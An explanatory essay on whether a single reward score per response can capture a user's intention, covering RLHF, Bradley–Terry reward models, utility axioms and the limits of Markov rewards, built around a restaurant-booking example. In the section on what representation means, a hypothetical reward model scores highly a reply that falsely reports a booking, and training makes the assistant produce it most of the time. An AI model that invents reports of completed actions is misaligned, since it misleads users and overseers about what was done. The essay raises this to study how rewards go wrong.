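# Can a single number per response represent what a user intended?

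## How a response comes to have one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It is best known for turning a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these picks to assign one real number to any response. This number is the response's score, which many papers call the reward. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to write responses with high scores.

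In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the modern form of the method to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. The idea that everything in life can be measured on one scale is much older, and Lambert finds it in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism.

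A user's intention, though, rarely looks like a quantity. It is what the user wants done, including any conditions, exceptions and open points, whether or not it appears in the prompt (the text the user sends). Suppose someone asks an assistant for a table for six on Friday, outside if it is dry. The guests disagree about food, and the user never mentions a budget and may not have one in mind. A few messages later, the user changes Friday to Saturday. Whether one score per response can represent an intention like this depends a good deal on where the score comes from.

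### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a model that can only continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, it might continue with questions about Germany and Italy. Developers first train it on example requests with good answers until it replies in the right form. Annotators then compare two responses to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for marking a tie.

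Most of that detail is then discarded. Lambert reports that common practice is to keep only which response won. Meta used the strength of annotators' preferences when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank. The winning response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

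An annotator compares two replies about the dinner. Reply A offers a terrace table for six on Friday and a move indoors if it rains. Reply B offers the same table but no plan for rain. The annotator picks A.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two replies. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the chance that a person prefers A:

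P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that people favour A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and no gap gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A gap of 1 means that people favour A by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of those odds.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this formula from a model of how people choose. An annotator perceives each response's score plus some random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly.

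At first the reward model's scores are meaningless. For every comparison in the data, training computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a vote for B gives a loss of 1.31, so a vote that the scores made unlikely changes the model more. If 73 of every 100 annotators vote for A, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. If all of them vote for A, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the scores move apart, and only the rest of the data and the end of training limit the gap. Developers usually go through the data just once to avoid overfitting.

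Under the definition in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), a higher score therefore means only that the raters behind the data are more likely to prefer that response to a lower-scoring one for the same prompt.

### From a score to behaviour

The assistant writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model scores each completed response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of the words in responses that scored well and lowers it for the rest. One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the assistant answer the same prompt several times, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four replies scoring 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the best reply gets an adjusted score of about +1.4, the worst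 about −1.4 and the middle two 0. The adjusted score applies equally to every word of a reply, so if a reply has the right day but the wrong number of seats, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

On its own, this process can push the assistant towards odd text that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, and a setting called β controls the size of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues solve the resulting problem in closed form. They show that the ideal new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and start out equally likely. With β at 1, the assistant ends up writing A 73% of the time, the same figure as before. That rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and to more than 99.99% with β at 0.1.

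Not every score is produced this way any more. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, though still through the Bradley–Terry formula. Another language model can replace the human annotators, and a program can check answers in mathematics and code. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which a company trains ten or more specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then merges their skills into one model. When an assistant works as an agent, such as by searching for restaurants and filling in the booking form, it typically gets one reward at the end of the run. Despite these changes, the optimiser usually still receives a single number.

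### Intention, preference and score

A high-scoring reply is easily mistaken for what the user wanted, and the field's vocabulary makes the mistake easier. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for putting preferences, goals, intents, desires and values under the one label "reward". They cite the InstructGPT paper as a case where "intents" became a reward function. Other formal tools exist for these concepts. For intentions, they point to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as partial plans. The dinner fits this description fairly well, since the user has a plan with an alternative for rain, an unspecified budget and a date that can still change.

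A preference contains much less than an intention. It is a person's ranking of one option over another in some circumstances, and it doesn't include the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people use the word for a disposition to choose an option, for liking it more, and for a considered judgement that it is better, and that a person can have one of these without the others. In the usual pipeline, the ranking comes from an annotator who has no stake in the result and is asked something like how well each response follows the instructions. The score is even further from the user's intention, because it is a number fitted to a great many preferences, nearly all of them about other people's prompts.

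Scores can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries and planning travel. Booking a table looks like such a task. If a single score still works badly for it, much of the trouble will presumably come from the weather, the other guests, the lack of any mention of money and the change of day.

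Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, offer a notation that keeps these things apart. The user has an intention i and picks a prompt x, which states i only partly. The assistant returns a response y. The value of that response, u(i, y), depends on the intention and not on the prompt. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with the intention held fixed:

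P(y₁ over y₂, given i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂))))

An annotator sees the prompt x but not the intention i behind it, so they guess the intention and judge the response y accordingly. Often the guess covers several possible intentions, some likelier than others. For that case, Pitis and colleagues define the value of a response to a prompt as the average of u(i, y), weighted by the probability of each intention given x.

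Once the intention is fixed, u(i, y) is one number, so Pitis and colleagues have already assumed that a known intention fits on a single scale. They locate the difficulty in the gap between x and i. That gap is wide, since they report that human annotators agree on such comparisons only about 65% of the time. For comparison, under the formula, two people independently judging replies with scores of 2 and 1 would agree 61% of the time. Standard training treats all such disagreement as random error around one pair of scores, whether the annotators were careless or had different diners in mind.

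### What the number depends on

The phrase "one number per response" does not specify which facts the number depends on. Here, z is added context, such as the forecast or the user's circumstances, and h is the conversation so far.

| The score depends on | Written | What it can register about the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| the response alone | r(y) | whether the reply is clear and polite, but not whether anyone wanted a table |
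| prompt and response | r(x, y) | whether the reply offers six seats on Friday |
| prompt, context and response | r(x, z, y) | whether an outdoor table suits Friday's weather |
| the whole conversation | r(h, y) | whether the reply still offers Friday after the user has moved to Saturday |

The standard form is r(x, y), the score for response y to prompt x. In a conversation with several turns, developers can treat everything said so far as one long prompt, so r(x, y) can cover the change of day. According to Lambert, though, annotators normally compare only the replies to the last message. The standard setup also treats each prompt and its response as a separate episode, in which the response has no effect on what the user says next. A question about the budget is therefore scored only as a piece of text, without counting any better booking it might lead to.

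Some complaints about single numbers are really about missing inputs. A terrace booking can score 2 on a dry Friday and −1 on a wet one without contradiction. Each score is a single number, and together they match the user's condition exactly. But a reward model that never receives the forecast has to give the booking the same score on both Fridays.

### What it means to represent an intention

The word "represent" causes its own confusion, because people who disagree about whether a score represents an intention may be asking for different things.

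Ranking is the least demanding test. A third reply, C, offers a table for four. The user would rank A first, then B, then C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce that order, as do scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 or of 200, 1 and 0.

Someone who also cares about strength of preference will not accept all of these. Forgetting the rain is a small fault in a dry July, while leaving two guests without seats ruins the evening, so the gaps between the scores should reflect that difference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, scores of 2 and 1.9 make the choice between A and B nearly even, at 52%, compared with 73% for scores of 2 and 1.

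Training succeeds if optimising for the score leads the assistant to do what the user intended. Whether it does depends on the scores of all the replies the assistant could write, including those that no annotator compared. Suppose reply D confidently reports a booking that was never made, and the reward model, which was trained on nothing like it, gives it a 3. The model still ranks A, B and C perfectly, but if all four replies start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained assistant writes D 64% of the time.

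Errors in the gaps between scores, however, can be harmless. If D is removed and A, B and C score 2, 1.9 and 0, the assistant writes A only 49% of the time when β is 1, but almost always when β is 0.01. With a penalty that light, hardly anything matters except which reply scores highest. Whether the strengths matter therefore depends partly on β, which engineers set for the whole training run rather than for each request.

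## When numbers can represent a ranking or a goal

Numbers can represent a ranking of a finite set of options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is better or the two are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

The proof scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For example, the options could be the dinner replies A (with a plan for rain), B (without one) and C (a table for four), plus a reply E that rewords B. A is at least as good as all four replies, so it scores 4. B and E score 3 each, and C scores 1.

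This always works. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X's count is no lower than Y's. If X is strictly better than Y, X's count is higher because it includes X itself, while Y's does not. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases. Conversely, numbers can represent a ranking only if it is complete and transitive, because any two numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is transitive.

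*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of a cycle. Two thirds of the judgements favour the first response over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each majority implies a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps should add up to about 2.08. But the gaps around a loop of any three numbers add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A group of voters can produce such a cycle even when each voter is consistent. A single person can also break the theorem's other condition by being unable to rank two restaurants at all.

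A language model builds each reply from a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, up to some maximum length, so the set of possible replies is finite and the theorem applies. But with 100,000 fragments and a limit of 1,000 per reply, there are about 10^5000 possible replies, which is too many to score by counting.

### A ranking that no numbers fit

Numbers can't always represent a ranking of infinitely many options. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954. It uses lexical priority, a ranking in which no gain on a lower consideration can outweigh any loss on a higher one. Suppose a diner with a severe allergy always prefers the safer restaurant, however small the difference, and considers comfort only when two restaurants are equally safe. Safety and comfort can each be any real number from 0 to 1.

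Suppose some function u gave every restaurant a number that matched this ranking. At any safety level s, the most comfortable restaurant beats the least comfortable one, so u(s, 1) is greater than u(s, 0) and there is an interval between them. At any higher safety level t, even the least comfortable restaurant beats the most comfortable one at s, so the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own interval, and each interval contains a fraction that no other interval contains. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a list, but Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that no list can hold all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions for each interval to contain a different one, so u cannot exist.

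The diner's ranking is complete and transitive, so the only obstacle to representing it with numbers is how many options there are. If safety comes in whole points from 0 to 100 and comfort in whole points from 0 to 9, then 10 × safety + comfort matches the ranking, because one point of safety adds 10 and comfort can add at most 9. Rounding only safety is enough, since safety + comfort/2 matches the ranking even when comfort can be any real number from 0 to 1.

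Debreu's example therefore can't rule out a score for every reply. But it is a problem for scoring policies, because a policy gives each reply a probability and probabilities vary continuously. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and proves that no real-valued function can represent some lexical rankings of policies.

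The formula 10 × safety + comfort ranks all individual restaurants correctly but still gives a less safe policy a higher expected score. A policy that averages 90 points of safety and 0 of comfort has an expected score of 900, while one that averages 89.5 and 9 has an expected score of 904.

### Gambles and the size of gaps

A ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine which gambles someone prefers. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) explain in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that someone who prefers x to y and y to z might or might not prefer y to a coin toss between x and z. An assistant is always a gamble, because it writes different replies with different probabilities. Training raises its expected score, which is the average weighted by those probabilities, so these averages need to rank gambles correctly.

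In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out four axioms under which such numbers exist. Two are completeness and transitivity again, but now they apply to gambles too. For example, the user must have a view on whether getting reply B for certain is better than a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which the user is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Lexical priority violates this. Suppose C is now an allergic reaction, and the diner will not accept any risk of one in return for a nicer table. The gamble is then worse than B at every p below 1 and better than B at p = 1, so there is no p at which the diner is indifferent.

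Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it with the example of a coin that has landed but is still covered. The user picks A or B, and gets that option if the coin shows tails but gets C if it shows heads. Anyone who prefers A to B should pick A, since the choice only matters if the coin shows tails.

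That argument is hard to fault, yet an ordinary budget can violate the axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an abstract example of a limit on an average, which can be restated in terms of restaurants. A company wants the best food it can get with an average bill of at most $40 a head. The choices are a $60 restaurant with food rated 9, a $40 one rated 6 and a $20 one rated 4. Always booking the $60 restaurant exceeds the limit, so always booking the $40 one is better. If half of the bookings in each plan are replaced with the $20 restaurant, the average bills become $40 and $30, both within the limit. The average ratings become 6.5 and 5, so the plan that includes the $60 restaurant is now better and the preference has reversed.

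If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that ranking gambles by expected utility matches the person's own ranking. The converse also holds. One such assignment gives the best outcome 1, the worst 0, and every outcome in between its break-even probability. For example, if A is the best outcome and C the worst, and a user is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.95.

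Doubling these numbers gives 2, 1.9 and 0, one of the sets of scores from the dinner example. If these scores are utilities, the user would accept up to a 5% risk of a table for four to get a plan for rain. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the user would accept a risk of up to 50%. Utilities are unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so 23, 22 and 3 (ten times the first set, plus 3) describe the same user as 2, 1.9 and 0. Squaring 2, 1.9 and 0 gives 4, 3.61 and 0, which keeps the order but raises the acceptable risk to almost 10%.

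A single utility therefore has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the same point about rewards, which it compares to the expressions of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express.

None of this guarantees that a reward model learns the right gaps. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) sets out the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But its code assumes that reward models trained on people's choices agree with the theorem's four axioms. It adds this assumption as a further axiom, which the computer accepts without proof.

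### Goals pursued one step at a time

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning concerns agents that act many times in a row, such as robots and game players. The agent gets a reward after each step and tries to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers now call this the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's dogmas and points out that anyone who accepts it must also accept that all options can be compared.

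Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences the hypothesis is true of. They start from preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. If preferences over gambles on histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the resulting change in utility. For example, a step that raises the utility from 3 to 5 earns a reward of 2.

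This already makes the hypothesis true, but the reward for a step may then depend on everything that came before. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. The five axioms hold exactly when utility has the form

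u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for step t.

A booking agent can easily violate the fifth axiom. Suppose it has paid a deposit at either the trattoria or the bistro and must now confirm one of them. Confirming the one where it paid is better, so the preference reverses depending on where the deposit is. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference but not reverse it, so no choice of factors fits both cases. The usual remedy is to include the deposit in the description of the agent's situation. Confirming the trattoria after paying there is then a different step from confirming it after paying at the bistro, and each can have its own reward.

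The earlier paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task by the desired behaviour, in one of three ways: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions an agent goes through. For each kind, it proves that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

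One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent's state is just its position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going south, east or west. If all four policies are optimal from every square, then every direction is optimal on every square, so an agent that wanders at random does as well as one that walks straight. Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to their fifth axiom, because whether a step is good depends on steps taken elsewhere.

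Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

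Abel and Ho overstate the theorem by implying that every finite environment contains an inexpressible task. If the agent makes one choice and then stops, a reward of 1 for every acceptable choice and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies. An assistant that writes one reply and receives one score is in much the same position.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine whether a Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking of policies, not just pick out the best one, for goals that people might want to set. They find that it usually can't for three broad classes of goals.

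Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards. Suppose two people dine together every week, and the agent should maximise the average satisfaction of whichever of them does worse. Italian food gives the first diner 1 and the second 0, and Thai food does the opposite. Always choosing the same cuisine leaves one diner with an average of 0, while tossing a coin each week gives both an average of 0.5, so the coin toss is best. Under any single reward, though, the coin toss has an expected value halfway between those of the two cuisines, so it can never beat both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking only if that ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. This also rules out lexical priority, where one objective always comes before another, except in degenerate cases. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps lexical priority by using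 a list of rewards in order of importance and a matching version of the fifth axiom. Researchers have disagreed in print about whether AI in general needs more than one reward.

In risk-sensitive tasks, risk matters as well as the average total. Someone may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root, which gives the certain option a score of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can have this effect in general. If two such rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The proof assumes that each step counts for at least half as much as the one before, which is nearly always true in practice. The limitation arises because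 whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

Modal tasks concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A user might similarly want to be able to cancel every booking. In any one environment, a developer could work out which states allow a return and penalise all the others. But those states differ between environments, so no single ordinary reward expresses the task in all of them. Skalse and Abate consider it unsatisfactory to list the states by hand, since the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents learn in unknown environments.

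### One score for a whole response

Much of this matters less when a reply gets one score at the end, because the reward model's score can depend on everything in the finished text. For example, a whole walk can score 1 if it is straight and 0 if it isn't. The fifth axiom and the impossible tasks of Abel and colleagues are about adding up rewards for separate steps. Both apply again if an assistant gets a separate score for each message in a conversation and each score depends only on the latest message.

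The theorem about risk also no longer applies, because a developer can take the square root of the total before using it as the score. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a step-by-step reward can reshape the totals in any way. They give this exception little weight because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Text generation has this shape, however, because a model can reach a partial reply only by writing its words in order.

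Subramani and colleagues apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to whole trajectories, and the same argument works for whole replies. One number per reply can represent a user's preferences over gambles on replies only if those preferences satisfy all four axioms. Their paper also gives an example that violates the axioms, the goal of reaching some outcome with at least a given probability. Suppose a user wants at least half of an assistant's suggestions to be vegetarian restaurants and doesn't mind how far above half it goes. If vegetarian suggestions score higher than others, the best policy suggests only vegetarian restaurants, and if all suggestions score the same, the assistant has no incentive to reach half.

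With several objectives, whether one number is enough depends largely on where the developer takes the minimum. If the two diners care about the worse-off person at each dinner, each restaurant's score can be the lower of its two satisfaction levels. Italian and Thai get 0, and a compromise that gives both diners 0.6 gets 0.6. Subramani and colleagues prove that one number per trajectory is enough for any rule of this kind that is applied to each trajectory before averaging. If the diners instead care about the lower of their two long-run averages, the coin toss is again better than either cuisine, and no score per restaurant can express that.

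Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a coin toss between two replies is never the only best policy. Adding the penalty usually makes the ideal policy a mixture, as Zeng and colleagues' formula implies. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, equal scores produce an even split and a gap of 0.85β produces a split of 70 to 30. A developer could in principle get any mixture by adjusting the scores. But the required scores would depend on β and on how likely the starting model was to give each reply, so they would no longer measure only how good each reply is for the user.

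Modal goals are still awkward to represent with a number, because they can depend on facts that the reward model may never receive, such as the weather forecast or whether a restaurant accepts cancellations.

### Scoring the intended response 1 and everything else 0

One easy answer to all these difficulties is to give the intended response a score of 1 and every other response 0. This always works in the sense that such a score exists and ranks the intended response first. If several responses would do, they can all get 1. Skalse and Abate prove something similar for agents that act step by step. Any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other. They call this version of the question "rather trivial", so they ask about the ranking of all policies.

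Someone has to know the right answer before they can assign the 1. If a developer already knew which of the 10^5000 possible replies the user intended, they could send that reply and skip the training. The counting proof and the algorithm of Abel and colleagues have the same weakness, because the proof starts from a complete ranking and the algorithm from a fully specified task. Mathematics and code are partial exceptions, because a program can often identify a correct answer that nobody wrote down in advance, but no such program exists for judging whether a dinner is pleasant.

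*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a procedure for designing rewards by hand. The designer lists the objectives of a task, asks why each one matters until only fundamental objectives remain, and chooses measurable quantities to stand in for them. The designer then asks people for their preferences and looks for weights that agree with the answers. This produces a region of possible weights, all of which fit what people said.

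A score of 1 or 0 also treats all failures alike. Reply C, the table for four, and reply D, the invented booking, both get 0. Abel and colleagues make the same complaint about tasks that specify only the best behaviour. In one grid world, an agent that walks straight into a fire and an agent that never leaves the start both miss the goal, but walking into the fire is much worse. Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

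Suppose an assistant starts out writing A 1% of the time, C 9% and D 90%, and that A scores 1 while C and D score 0. Under the formula for the drift penalty, the ideal trained assistant writes A 2.7% of the time when β, the penalty's weight, is 1, and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.1. In both cases D remains ten times as likely as C, because their equal scores leave their ratio unchanged.

Even the higher figure holds only if the assistant finds A during training. If the assistant learns from groups of eight replies, about 92% of the groups at the start will not contain A. Every reply in such a group scores 0, so none is above or below the average and the assistant learns nothing from the group. If the score ranked C above D, the assistant could learn from many of those groups to stop inventing bookings, even before it had ever written A.

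## What kind of quantity the learned score is

A score of 2 for reply A and 1 for reply B doesn't mean A is twice as good as B, just as a day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees, so the ratio depends on the scale. A set of numbers supports only the conclusions that would also follow from any other set that represents the same thing equally well.

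Psychologists had to consider what kind of quantity a score is because physicists doubted that they could measure anything. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science took up the question, and the physicist Norman Campbell argued that measurement requires a way of adding things together. We can add two weights by putting them on the same pan of a balance, but we have no similar way to add two sensations. From 1946 onwards, the psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that assigning numbers by a consistent rule counts as measurement. In his view, what matters is the scale type, which is determined by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record.

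Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe a later school that kept Stevens's scale types but found his definition of measurement too loose. Under this school's theory, a researcher must first show that the observations follow a pattern that numbers can reproduce, then find every other set of numbers that reproduces it equally well.

| Scale type | Permitted changes | Example | What stays the same |
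|---|---|---|---|
| ordinal | any change that keeps the order | places in a race | which is higher |
| interval | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | temperature in °C | how one gap compares with another |
| shift only | adding a constant | Bradley–Terry scores for one prompt | the size of each gap |
| ratio | multiplying by a positive number | age, distance | how many times larger one is |
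| absolute | none | a head count | everything |

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if every permitted change of scale leaves it true or leaves it false. Luce and Suppes give an example with ordinal numbers, which could be annotators' marks for two groups of replies. The first group gets 1, 4 and 5 and the second gets 2, 3 and 6, so the second has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3.33. Replacing the marks 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 2.1, 5, 6 and 6.1 preserves their order but gives the first group the higher mean, 4 against 3.4. If the marks record only order, it is meaningless to call either group better on average. Comparing medians is still meaningful, since the first group has the higher median both times.

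### Gaps within one prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 are equivalent to 102 and 101, so it is meaningless to say that A scores twice as much as B, or that a reply is acceptable because its score is positive. It is meaningful to say that A beats B by as much as B beats C. The size of a single gap is also meaningful, as in "the gap between A and B is 1", because doubling every score would change the predicted probability of each choice.

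Ratios are meaningful when the model is written in another form. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also give each option a positive strength, whose logarithm is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 correspond to strengths of 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing the first strength by the second gives the odds that people favour A. This ratio describes how often people choose A, so a small improvement that everyone notices can have enormous odds.

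The same problem affects the unit. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no fixed unit. Bradley–Terry scores do have one, but it comes from the spread of the annotators' errors, which the formula assumes is the same for every comparison. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the spread differ between prompts and find that choices then determine only the true gap divided by the spread. Annotators choose the better response 73% of the time when the true gap and the spread are both 1, and also when both are 2, as they might be for a vaguer request. Equal score gaps under two prompts therefore needn't mean equally large improvements.

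Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a reply could help determine the spread for a prompt. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known strengths can do this, but not if each reply can be given a number so that the strengths are the differences between those numbers. For example, strengths of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C leave the spread undetermined, because they are the differences between 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A single pair of replies always leaves the spread undetermined, and most prompts in their training data had only one pair.

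It isn't obvious how a reward model learns gaps from choices. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. Repeated choices by many people would reveal something about strength, but Sun and colleagues note that annotators typically compare each response only once. By contrast, a public ranking of 130 language models that they cite used 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in more than 26,000 on average.

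A reward model makes up for this by generalising. If replies with too few seats lose comparisons in many other bookings, the model can give C a low score even with few votes on C. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, the gaps between learned scores approach the gaps between true scores, if a true score exists and varies smoothly with the features of the text.

A developer who generates several replies and keeps the top one needs only the right order, so the gaps between scores hardly matter. The gaps do matter in Group Relative Policy Optimization, which subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. With scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the two middle replies get an adjusted score of 0. Squaring the scores keeps the order, but the adjusted scores become about +1.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −1, so training now discourages the middle replies. Adding a constant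 to every score for a prompt, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, has no effect because the adjustment removes it.

### Levels between prompts

Suppose a second prompt asks for a translation of the menu, and two replies to it score 7 and 6, while the booking replies score 2 and 1. Subtracting 10 from both translation scores would fit the annotators' comparisons equally well, because they never compared a translation with a booking. The data therefore can't support the claim that both translations are better than both bookings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns for this reason against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

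The constant added to each prompt's scores is harmless for one user with one request, since the assistant only has to choose among replies to that request. A developer can also compare two assistants by their average scores on the same prompts, because the constants cancel. But averages over different prompts are not comparable, and a developer can't set one threshold for all prompts below which the assistant should ask a question instead of answering.

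Developers pool scores across prompts, for example to pick training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this practice in *Poolwise*. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of the whole pool. The selected responses had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the mean rating of the top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

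The levels therefore contained useful information, and the largest fall was for a model trained only on pairwise comparisons, which do not determine the levels. Presumably, a network that learns to give mistakes low scores will score every response low when a hard prompt draws only bad ones. This is helpful, but the training objective does not guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models of two sizes with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger size, the model trained with the target selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model trained without it, even though it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% of pairs against 76.1%).

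Sun and colleagues propose having annotators compare replies to different prompts, which would make score levels comparable across prompts. They show that such pairs tend to have larger gaps, so annotators should get more of them right. But an annotator who prefers a good translation to a bad booking is presumably judging how well each reply does its own task. The resulting levels would measure success at the task, but a user who badly needs a table might value even a mediocre booking more than a perfect translation.

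### The cycle test

Score gaps between replies to the same prompt are meaningful only if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test. It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first reply to the second. A share of 73% has log-odds of about 1, an even split has 0, and swapping the two replies reverses the sign. One score per reply can reproduce all the observed log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

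Score gaps around a cycle of comparisons always add up to zero, so log-odds that add up to anything else can't be score gaps. Conversely, if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero, they are score gaps. We can give one reply a score of 0 and score every other reply by adding up the log-odds along a path of comparisons from the first reply to it. Every path gives the same total, so the scores are consistent.

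The test rules out more than majority cycles. Suppose 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Each preference has log-odds of about 1, and these must add, so A must beat C with log-odds of about 2, or 88%. If 95% actually prefer A to C, the log-odds are 2.94 and no scores fit, even though the majority preferences consistently rank A first, B second and C third.

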